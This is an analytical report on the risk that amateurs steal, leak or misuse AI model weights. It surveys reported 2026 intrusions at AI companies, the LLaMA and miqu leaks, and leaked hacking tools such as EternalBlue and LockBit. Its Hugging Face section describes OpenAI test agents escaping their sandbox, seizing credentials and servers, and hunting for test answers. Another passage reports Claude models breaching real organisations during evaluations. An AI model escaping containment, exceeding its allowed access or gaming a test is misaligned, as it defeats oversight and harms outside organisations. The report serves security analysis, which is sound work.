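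The point about profit applies to a thief who competes with the original service on price. Somebody who wants to run the model for their own purposes needs no customers. A criminal seller could also offer use of the model without filters or bans, which the developer does not sell. It is uncertain whether enough people would pay for this to cover the cost of the hardware. Extortion, which Banerjee doesn't mention, would not require the thief to run the model. A gang could demand money for not publishing the weights, and if the developer refused, the gang would have a reason to publish them so that its next victim took the threat seriously.

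Others might publish weights without wanting money. Banerjee lists activists who believe AI models should be open to all, and giving weights away would cost much less than selling access to them. The activists would still need to be able to steal the weights or find a sympathetic insider. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, the LLaMA and Mistral leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Those leaks show that people will publish weights they already have, but they don't show that closely guarded weights are easy to obtain.

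Nevo illustrated the insider problem with a calculation. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and that the company is 98 percent sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them would leak the weights is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak. With ten employees, the chance of a leak would fall to 18 percent. The 98 percent is an illustration rather than a measured rate, and it could be much too low for carefully chosen staff. But the example shows why a developer can trust every individual employee and still face a serious risk from all of them together.

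Banerjee's case for discounting amateurs as thieves is therefore much stronger than any case for discounting them as users of stolen weights. The best argument that second-hand use doesn't matter is his point about resale value, that stolen frontier weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. This holds only if the stolen model can't do anything dangerous that the open ones can't.

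### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 scores cover only theft and don't estimate how likely a thief is to publish or sell the weights. Nevo and colleagues warned that the threat might be greater than their assessments suggested, partly because new tools could make existing attacks accessible to more people. They marked seven kinds of attack that could change very rapidly. Three of the seven (deceiving employees, cracking passwords and getting an AI system to run code) are among the ten open to OC1.

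In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered the views of 20 experts, ten in person and ten remotely, for their study of algorithmic insights. They kept the five classes of attacker unchanged. The experts judged several kinds of attack feasible even for OC1, including using exposed credentials, deceiving employees and compromising outside software that a company uses. In 2024, the last of these had scored only 1 for OC1.

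The later study concerned insights, which exist in many more places than weights do, so its results do not show that amateurs became more capable within a year. Its experts also gave yes-or-no answers on feasibility, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score could therefore mean that most experts thought an attack possible, even if they expected it to fail most of the time. The study is better evidence about why amateurs succeed when they do, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute mainly to human and process failures at the target rather than to the attacker's technical skill.

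Evidence that AI has made less-skilled attackers more capable comes mainly from AI companies. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its models could help people carry out the steps after an initial break-in that they previously lacked the knowledge to perform. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Is Handing Hackers Tools That Once Belonged to Elite Attackers*, the company studied 832 accounts it had banned over a year, and the share of attackers it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* adds that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

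Those figures do not measure how many attacks succeeded or how well attackers used each technique. Anthropic's risk score also depends on how capable the model is of enabling the harm and how risky the interface is, with coding tools scoring near the top. The share of high-risk users could therefore have risen partly because the models improved. Claude graded each attacker's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, so a user could look more skilled than they were if the model supplied most of the expertise. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid its monitoring. Their absence could partly explain the narrow gap between 16 and 20 techniques.

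The idea that tools can replace skill is much older than AI assistants. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, gives the example of "script kiddies", who attacked computers they did not understand with programs other people had written. As those programs spread, the number of potential attackers grew, and he expects AI to speed this up. Irregular, the security company of Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND study, has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Offense at Scale* similarly argues that if AI makes each attack much cheaper, attackers will be able to probe more of a large organisation's systems and will succeed more often with complex attacks.

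Whether AI moves an amateur up a class depends on what the amateur lacks. A good assistant can supply knowledge and shorten weeks of work, and knowledge and time are two of the main differences between OC1 and OC2. By the 2024 scores, moving from OC1 to OC2 would increase the number of feasible attacks from 10 to 15, and all five additions involve software or suppliers. Small improvements at each step would also compound over a whole attack. If help from AI raised the chance of success at each of three independent steps from 30 to 50 percent, the chance of completing all three would rise from 2.7 to 12.5 percent.

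Reaching OC3 would be harder. Another 14 kinds of attack become feasible at that level, and some of them, such as bribing employees or gaining physical access to sensitive systems, require money or people on site. AI assistance would help little with these, so an amateur might match a professional group in attacking software but remain far behind in everything else.

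## Reported break-ins and unauthorised access at AI companies

Between March and October 2026, outsiders, professional testers and AI models got into systems that AI companies meant to keep private, where they reached draft announcements, source code, internal messages and, reportedly, a restricted model. No public report shows that any of them copied a closed frontier model's weights. The cases show which mistakes AI companies make and how much skill an intruder needs to exploit them.

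### Access that took little skill

In March 2026, anyone could read nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents online. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic had misconfigured its content management system, which made uploaded files public by default. They included draft blog posts about Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that the drafts reportedly described as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities.

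Nobody had to break in to read these files. A company has no reason to keep model weights in software for preparing blog posts, but the same configuration mistake on a server that stored a model could have let an amateur download it. Nevo and colleagues count exploiting badly configured systems among the ten kinds of attack open to amateurs.

In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations for testing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the release and used the model regularly afterwards. The group went through an outside vendor and made an "educated guess about the model's online location", according to Techzine's *As Mythos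 fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster*. The group claimed it only wanted to play with new models.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, but Anthropic was still investigating and had not confirmed the account. The members' skill is also uncertain. Someone who guesses an address correctly normally still needs a valid login, so the vendor's access probably mattered more than the guess. If the account is right, people with no apparent criminal purpose used one of the most closely restricted models of its time without a copy of its weights.

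### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents are models running in software that lets them use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. These agents were part of an OpenAI test of how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and they were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied their software packages, then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass the test.

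One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The agents used exposed credentials and flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 production servers and take full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and several private test files, one of them 731 megabytes.

Hugging Face also stores customers' private models, so the intrusion could have exposed weights. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models but did not mention private ones. According to later findings reported in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Private models are also customer content, so on this account the agents didn't access any.

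The agents probably took no private models, but that conclusion depends on Hugging Face's records. The company found no bulk extraction from its databases, but Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that this finding covers only the logs it reviewed and doesn't prove that nothing was taken. The agents also read a stored object containing 136 keys, and they had enough access to make model theft a serious concern.

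They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post about the incident, argues that OpenAI should have to show that the escaped model did not copy its own weights elsewhere. The post concedes this seems unlikely, and no public evidence suggests it happened.

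The size of the weights gives only limited reassurance. If the model was as large as GLM-5.1, at 1.51 terabytes, its weights would be about 2,000 times the size of the 731-megabyte file. But the agents first reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI did not get the alert that led it to the intrusion until 19 July. Transferring 1.51 terabytes over those 11 days would require only about 13 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. Whether the agents could reach the storage that held the weights matters more than the size of the weights.

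OpenAI (2026) announced on its incident page that it had since deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. According to the technical report, the company also moved saved versions of the model to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. OpenAI had locked down the weights of this family of models by 23 July, but it then identified another version, which it did not shut down until almost a week later, on 29 July, even though it was responding to an emergency.

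The agents were far more capable than the amateurs in RAND's lowest class, who had little chance of exploiting unreported flaws according to RAND's 2024 scores. The agents' individual moves were less remarkable, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the novelty to the operator's speed and autonomy. Persistence also helped, because most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). To repeat the attack, an amateur would need a similarly capable model that did not refuse to help.

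Once one agent had obtained a credential, others could use it without repeating the work. The agents posted what they found on an improvised message board, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in a place that required no login, and used it to regain administrator access. People can share stolen credentials in the same way, so a skilled intruder can give access to others who could not have broken in themselves.

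### What professional testers reached

Hacktron AI, a security startup, got from OpenAI's public discussion forum to its private code in about two days. The work began on 23 July, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), and the team reported getting into the code on 25 July. Hacktron was working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws.

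Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* identifies outdated image-processing software on the forum and a badly configured login system as the two main weaknesses. Together they let the researchers take over employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and, through them, reach the private code. The researchers proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had got in. They said they then stopped, without studying or downloading the code.

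Claude Opus 5 wrote the program that exploited the forum's image software, after attempts with an earlier version of Claude had failed. The researchers did the rest by hand. They used a version of Claude with relaxed restrictions, which Anthropic offers to authorised security researchers. An amateur with an ordinary account would have had less help from the model and would have known less about what to do once inside.

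OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid the researchers $6,500. The researchers stopped there, so it is not known whether a thief could have got from the code to the weights. Source code might reveal where a company stores its models or how its software reaches them, but a thief would still need further access to read the weights.

The testers who got into Anthropic's Slack in October exploited vulnerabilities in third-party software, according to thezvi. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their work on Slack, a messaging service. Staff messages could help an intruder impersonate a colleague or find a carelessly shared password. He says most of the important hacks in this period did little damage because testers and other well-meaning hackers carried them out, which he considers lucky and doesn't expect to continue.

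Most of these cases involved outside software or suppliers. The Mythos Preview group reportedly went through a vendor, Hacktron started with forum software made by another company, and OpenAI's agents escaped through an outside company's package program. A developer that guards its weights carefully may still depend on the security of companies that have never handled them.

### Exposed keys and models inside apps

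Finding keys exposed in public, as OpenAI's agents did, is closer to what an amateur could manage than anything the agents did later. Nevo and colleagues score the use of exposed passwords or keys as one of the three most feasible attacks for the lowest class of attacker. People publish keys by accident, for example by leaving one in a program or dataset they share. Besides the 14 credentials they found in July, OpenAI's agents had found six exposed Hugging Face keys in May, during unrelated training, and used them to create a repository on the site.

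Anyone who uses a key gets its owner's permissions. If the owner works for a company that keeps an unpublished model on Hugging Face, a stranger with the key may be able to download the model as easily as an employee could. The stranger would then have stolen the weights without exploiting a software flaw. However, OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers, so their success with exposed keys does not show how many private models such keys would give access to.

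Keys can also leak from the companies that store them for users. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier incident in which Hugging Face suspected that outsiders had accessed some of the secrets stored on Spaces, the part of its site where developers run applications. Hugging Face revoked some keys and notified the people affected.

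Smaller companies' models and customised versions of open models are most at risk from this kind of carelessness. A key to somebody's Hugging Face account would not normally give access to the servers where OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its best models. An amateur would need a key to those servers, or to a forgotten copy stored somewhere less secure.

Some developers put models inside phone apps, which gives users the weights even though the developers don't mean to publish them. An app that runs its model offline must store the weights on the phone. Encrypting them is only a partial defence, because the user owns the phone that decrypts them. The developer can't protect these weights by guarding a server, and users can take as long as they like to extract them.

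Models that fit on a phone are very small, though. One with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, about a thousandth of the size of GLM-5.1's published files. Extracting one may expose a developer's trade secret, but is unlikely to give an amateur a dangerous ability that free models lack. The example would matter more if developers began installing much more capable models on customers' machines.

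### Why an amateur may prefer stolen access

For someone who wants help with a single task, a stolen login to a frontier model is far more convenient than a stolen copy of the weights. The login works from an ordinary laptop, without the hardware and software needed to run the copy. The service also handles updates and may add web search or coding tools that don't come with the weights.

The Mythos Preview case shows why unauthorised access can be more appealing than stolen weights. The group reportedly gained access to the restricted model almost as soon as the selected testers did, while Anthropic paid to run it. The Decoder's report on the earlier leak quotes a draft describing the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Hobbyists who had stolen the weights instead might not have been able to afford to run them.

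Stolen access has serious drawbacks for anyone planning harm. The developer can cancel it, as OpenAI did when it revoked the affected sessions after Hacktron's report. The developer can also keep records of requests, which may lead investigators to the user. The user also can't fine-tune away the model's refusals as freely as someone with a copy of the weights could.

The developer's filters could also block a criminal with a stolen key. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the services blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A criminal might also switch to an open-weight model, unless the closed one was so much better that getting around its filters was worth the trouble.

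Monitoring protects the public only if the developer notices something wrong. Anthropic apparently learned of the Mythos Preview group from a journalist's enquiry or report, after the group had used the model repeatedly. A few ordinary questions from a vendor's account might look legitimate. A developer that discovers such access late can still end it, which it cannot do once weights are stolen.

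Stolen access to a hosted model is a good substitute for stolen weights when the task is short and the requests look innocent, which is probably the case for many petty criminals. The weights are more attractive to someone who needs months of use or wants to ask questions that would quickly get an account banned. The people who worry governments most, such as someone patiently seeking help with a biological weapon, are more likely to be in this position.

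### Distillation as a third route

Distillation doesn't require the weights or indefinite access to a model. OpenAI says it disrupted a distillation campaign that began on 1 July 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that the operators manipulated the models into revealing their hidden reasoning, which a model produces before it answers and OpenAI does not show to users. They started at low volumes and increased their activity sharply in late July.

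OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group. OpenAI competes with Moonshot AI and holds most of the evidence for this accusation. It said the operators had not broken its encryption, accessed stored conversations or compromised a database.

An amateur could copy the method by fine-tuning a small open model on a few thousand answers. That model might then imitate the larger model's style or improve at one narrow task. To approach a frontier model's general ability, the amateur would need far more answers and a large model to train on them. Producing a billion tokens of answers would cost up to $5,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, not counting training. The amateur would also need enough accounts to avoid attention, and engineers to turn the answers into a better model.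 Moonshot already trains large models, so it could use such answers.

### Thefts and attempts that stay out of the record

Organisations often fail to notice intruders. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Two of the three had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), although the intrusions dated back to April. These cases show that an intrusion can go unnoticed for months, but three are too few to give a rate, and a frontier developer probably watches its weights more closely than most organisations watch their servers.

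An alert doesn't guarantee a response either. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual network activity by its agents. Staff traced it to the test that was running and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents reached Hugging Face two weeks later.

Companies may also keep quiet about break-ins they discover. Hacktron's breach became public almost two months after it happened, even though the startup had good reason to advertise it and OpenAI could present it as a bug bounty that worked. A company whose most valuable model had been stolen would have much less to gain from an announcement.

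Failed attempts are the largest gap, because a success rate can't be calculated without them. Suppose that 1,000 independent attempts to steal a developer's weights had all failed. The chance of success per attempt would then be below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence, since

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

If only ten people had tried, the same calculation gives a chance that could be as high as 26 percent. The public record is empty in both cases. The data Khanna requested from the leading companies on every known attempt would help to distinguish between the two cases, but would leave out attempts that nobody detected.

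The table compares the break-ins and exposures of 2026 by the skill involved and what the people or agents reached.

| Case | Who got in | Skill | Weakness | What they reached | Closed model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's content system, March | Anyone who found the files | Very little | Files public by default | Nearly 3,000 internal documents | No sign of it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April (reported by Bloomberg) | Members of a private online forum | Uncertain, possibly low | A vendor's access and a guessed location | Use of a restricted model | No, access only |
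| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's agents | High | Exposed credentials and software flaws | Servers, private code, five customer datasets | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's research systems, July | OpenAI's agents | High | Software flaws and leftover keys | 956 stored secrets, administrator access | No public evidence of it |
| OpenAI's private code, July (public in September) | Hacktron, with help from Claude | Professional | Outdated forum software and a login flaw | Employee accounts and private code | No sign of it; the testers stopped |
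| Anthropic's Slack, October | Testers | Probably professional | Third-party software flaws | Internal messages | No sign of it |

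## What happened after earlier models and attack tools leaked

None of the reported break-ins is known to have given amateurs a closed frontier model, but other AI models have leaked. The best-known cases are NovelAI's image model in October 2022, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed miqu in January 2024. These leaks are good evidence of how copies spread, but they are poor evidence of how much harm a current frontier model would do, because all three models were weak by 2026 standards. Leaked hacking tools did far more damage, and security companies have tried to work out who used them and how soon after the leaks.

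### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI is an online service from the company Anlatan that generates stories and pictures, many of them in an anime style. In October 2022, intruders broke into the company's code storage on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, and the weights of its image model soon appeared online. The stolen model was closed, but it belonged to a small company and was a customised version of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could already download.

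Free programs already ran Stable Diffusion on gaming computers, so hobbyists only had to get those programs to load the leaked files. GitHub's public archive of takedown notices includes one about a user who had linked to the leaked model and posted a copy of Anlatan's server software. One of this user's repositories was apparently for a version that needed less graphics memory, so it would run on cheaper computers. The notice doesn't include the date when somebody first ran the model at home, but doing so required little technical work.

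A Hugging Face discussion headed *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* quotes another notice, about a notebook that distributed the leaked files. A notebook is a document containing code that people can often run from a web browser on a rented computer, so someone using one might not even need a gaming computer.

Anlatan responded by asking websites to remove copies. It told GitHub that it had now caught the same user distributing the model twice. Removal is harder still once people have merged leaked weights into other models. To merge two models with the same architecture, software averages each pair of corresponding weights:

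w = a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂

With a = 0.5, weights of 0.20 and 0.30 become 0.25. The merged file differs from both originals but can combine their abilities. In the same Hugging Face discussion, a user accused the publisher of Anything v3.0, another anime model, of infringing NovelAI's rights. Another participant dismissed the comments as spam, and the accusation alone isn't proof of where the model's weights came from.

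The notices document piracy of a product Anlatan sold, but they don't cover the images people made with the model. Stable Diffusion was already free and people could fine-tune it, so the leak mainly saved them the work of producing a better anime model.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It approved researchers case by case. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks used to test it.

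About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the weights, which let people download pieces of the files from one another's computers. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) dates the post to Friday, 3 March, and CyberScoop also gives Friday. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives Thursday evening, apparently in Indian time. It mentions only the smallest and largest models, while *Runaway LLaMA* describes the whole family. Several torrents were soon circulating, so anyone who wanted the full set could probably find it.

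The 4chan torrent wasn't the only source of the models. When The Verge asked the developer shawwn about repackaging the 4chan download, he replied that he had downloaded the models from Facebook (shawwn, 2023). The person who posted the torrent apparently had legitimate access too.

gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that on 4 March a user named David Rose announced he had finished the download and loaded the 7-billion-parameter model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 14 of those gigabytes. The best gaming cards of the time had 24 gigabytes, so the model fitted on an expensive home computer.

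About a week later, people could run the models on cheaper computers. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run them on a laptop's ordinary processor, with the weights quantised to 4 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model then took up about 4 gigabytes. *Runaway LLaMA* also describes people running the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook and the 65-billion-parameter one on a single A100, a processor made for data centres. Quantising a model and writing fast software for it takes skill, but once Gerganov and a few others had done this work, a laptop owner needed only to find the files and follow instructions.

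Meta asked websites to take down copies of the model but said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023). Someone proposed adding the torrent link to the model's page in Meta's GitHub account.

Takedown requests had a similar result in 2026, when Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that Anthropic got GitHub to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. One programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other languages, and his version stayed available. Code is much smaller than model weights and easier to copy, but Anthropic couldn't remove everything even with a strong legal claim and GitHub's cooperation.

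After the LLaMA leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. *Runaway LLaMA* documents milder misuse, in which users got a chatbot built on the 13-billion-parameter model to produce hateful text on the chat service Discord. The chatbot's maker said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so this misuse may not have resulted from the leak.

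The lack of documented crimes is weak evidence that there were none, because someone who receives a phishing email can't tell whether it was written with LLaMA. The leak also had limited time to make a difference. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, which people could get lawfully.

### miqu

In late January 2024, a model called miqu appeared on 4chan without a named developer. VentureBeat reports that some users thought Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company was known for releasing models with little fanfare. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and that a customer's employee had leaked it. He called it an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers (Dataconomy, 2024).

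Miqu needed almost no preparation before people could run it. The leaked copy was already quantised, and at 4 bits its 70 billion parameters fit on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards. Because Mistral had started from Llama 2, hobbyists also had software for its architecture. By the day after Mensch's statement, The Decoder had reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, on most of the tests users had run. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden sign of its origin, but this didn't stop people from using it.

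Mensch publicly acknowledged the model and played down its importance. Press coverage that week dealt with miqu's origin and performance, so it doesn't show whether anyone misused the model later. Llama 2 and Mixtral were already free, so miqu would have given a criminal only a modest improvement.

### Llama 3.1 405B and the effect of size

GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan in July 2024, the day before its official release. The model has 405 billion parameters, about six times as many as miqu. The sizes below are calculated from the parameter counts, and the download times assume a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

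| Model | Size at 16 bits | Download at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | 24-gigabyte cards needed to hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 130 GB | 2.9 hours | 32.5 GB | 2 |
| miqu (70B) | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 35 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 18 hours | 203 GB | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 (754B) | 1,508 GB | 34 hours | 377 GB | 16 |

A model's size limits who can use it more than it slows the download. Someone with a large enough disk could download the 405-billion-parameter model overnight, but would need nine gaming graphics cards to hold even a compressed version. Longport, a financial site, reported at the time that people could download the leaked model quickly but could not run it on ordinary graphics cards.

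The Llama 3.1 leak is a poor test of what hobbyists could have done with more time, because Meta published the model on 23 July and nobody had a reason to spend weeks adapting the leaked copy. Meta also released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, expected the 8-billion version to run comfortably on a range of consumer hardware, and most people at home would have chosen that one.

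In 2023, laptop owners ran the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, not the one with 65 billion. If only a developer's largest model leaked, laptop owners might have no small version to use.

The 405-billion-parameter model also shows how quickly a leaked model can fall behind. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it third among the 67 models tracked at its release, but 162nd among the 240 tracked now. It was the most capable of the leaked models described here, and many free models have since overtaken it. Even a complete record of its misuse would be weak evidence about a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

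### The NSA's hacking tools

On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The tools included EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to get into a computer); DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an attacker run further programs on that computer; and FuzzBunch, a program for launching exploits. CyberScoop's *That was fast* reports that tutorials for using EternalBlue and FuzzBunch circulated on underground forums from the day of the leak.

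The security company Below0Day scanned the internet for DoublePulsar four days later. Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) reports 30,626 infected machines on 18 April and 56,586 on 21 April. At a steady rate of growth, the number would have doubled about every three and a half days:

3 × ln 2 ÷ ln(56,586 ÷ 30,626) ≈ 3.4

Other counts varied widely. The Register's *Script kiddies pwn 1000s of Windows boxes using leaked NSA hack tools* (2017) cites preliminary scans that found 15,196 and around 41,000 infected machines. CyberScoop's *Leaked NSA tools, now infecting over 200,000 machines, will be weaponized* includes a count of 183,107 less than two weeks after the leak. Microsoft doubted the early figures, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA DoublePulsar malware leaked by Showdow Brokers may have infected upto 100,000*. But the scans all indicate that somebody was using the tools on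 thousands of computers within a week.

It is less clear how many people were doing this or how skilled they were. One person with an automated script could infect tens of thousands of machines. Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) reported more than 400,000 infections by early May and said it was unknown whether one attacker or several were responsible.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, thought "script kiddies" around the world had picked up the tools and infected everything they could find. He argued that a competent attacker would use DoublePulsar to install other malware, then remove it so that nobody else could take over the machine. This is a sensible reason to suspect amateurs, but it also means the scans would miss competent attackers who had already removed DoublePulsar. Cris Thomas of Tenable Network Security told IBTimes UK that blaming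 only script kiddies would be a mistake, because organised criminals and states would also have adopted the tools.

Later attacks support Thomas. By 24 April, ten days after the leak, a botnet called Adylkuzz was using EternalBlue, according to SecurityWeek. Its operators used other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency, according to Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar*. WannaCry followed on 12 May. It encrypted files and demanded payment on more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, including hospital computers, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer for his part in the conspiracy behind WannaCry, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the attack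 to a state-backed team.

Amateurs may have been among the first to use the NSA's leaked tools, but prosecutors blame a state for the best-known attack with them. A leak gives new tools to capable groups as well as amateurs, and the capable groups may do more with them.

### Babuk and LockBit

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand money for the key. In September 2021, a member of the Babuk ransomware gang leaked its source code, which a programmer has to compile into a working program. A year later, an insider leaked the builder of another gang, LockBit. The builder is a finished tool that generates customised ransomware from a settings file.

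Attackers adopted LockBit's leaked builder faster than Babuk's leaked code. Paganini (2022), in *Bl00dy ransomware gang started using leaked LockBit 3.0 builder in attacks*, reported that a recently formed gang was using the builder about a week after it leaked. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* found few signs through early 2022 that attackers had adapted Babuk's code. It identified ten ransomware families that used the code to attack ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one server. These families emerged from the second half of 2022 onwards, about a year after the leak.

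The difference in packaging probably explains much of the difference in speed. SentinelOne warned that researchers focus on Windows and can miss trends in attacks on other systems, so some ESXi versions may have been in use earlier. A few Windows versions had also appeared by then.

The users of Babuk's code ranged from small operations to famous gangs. Leaked chats from early 2021 showed that Conti, a large and well-organised gang, was struggling to get its own ESXi ransomware to work. A working version appeared in April 2022, and SentinelOne found enough code in common with Babuk's to suspect that Conti had used it. SentinelOne was much less certain of a link to REvil, another major gang. Attackers with fewer resources tended to change the code less. According to Dark Reading's *Multiple Ransomware Groups Adapt Babuk Code to Target ESXi VMs*, attackers had used most of the ten families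 in real attacks.

Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* has the best count for LockBit. It analysed 396 samples of the ransomware, 312 of which were made with the leaked builder, according to Security Affairs. In 77 of the 396 samples, or 19 percent, the ransom note didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made them. Other outsiders may have kept the name to frighten victims. In November 2023, Trend Micro observed one group that imitated LockBit closely and even set up a similar website.

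Many of the samples used the builder's default settings. Kaspersky attributed this to haste or laziness, but lack of skill could also explain it. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found that several groups using leaked code or builders demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while well-known gangs typically demand millions. Talos suggested that the low demands came from people working alone or new to ransomware. That is plausible, although a skilled attacker might also ask for little from an individual victim.

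The leaked LockBit builder made the difficult job of creating ransomware easy, but the rest of the crime, including breaking in, stayed as hard as before. Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware* describes one case in which the attacker exploited an exposed server and obtained an administrator's password before generating the ransomware.

The leak of LockBit's builder also removed the gang's control over who used its software. LockBit forbade attacks on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, but people with the leaked builder attacked companies there anyway. When police seized LockBit's servers and many of its decryption keys in February 2024, the keys didn't help people attacked with the leaked builder, because each independent attacker had generated their own.

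### How far the comparison holds

With both the leaked tools and the leaked models, a few skilled people did the difficult work, and many others could then use the result. The contrast between Babuk and LockBit suggests that the delay between a leak and its wider use depends heavily on how finished the leaked product is. Miqu came ready to run, and people were testing it within days, while laptop owners had to wait a week to run LLaMA. A frontier model in a private format with an unfamiliar architecture could take much longer.

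Defenders can weaken leaked hacking tools in ways that don't work on leaked models. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, a month before the leak, so the exploit worked only on computers whose owners had not installed the update. Many hadn't, as The Intercept (2017) pointed out after WannaCry. The Babuk leak helped defenders by allowing researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. No update can stop a leaked model from working, and although defenders can fix the flaws it finds, its user can ask it to look for more.

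An attack tool is also built for a specific purpose. Someone who runs ransomware on a victim's computer will encrypt files whether or not they understand how it works. A language model can help with many more kinds of harm, but the user has to choose an aim, ask useful questions and act on the answers. Most people who downloaded LLaMA probably wanted to chat with it or experiment. Newer models narrow this difference because they can work as agents and carry out many of the steps themselves.

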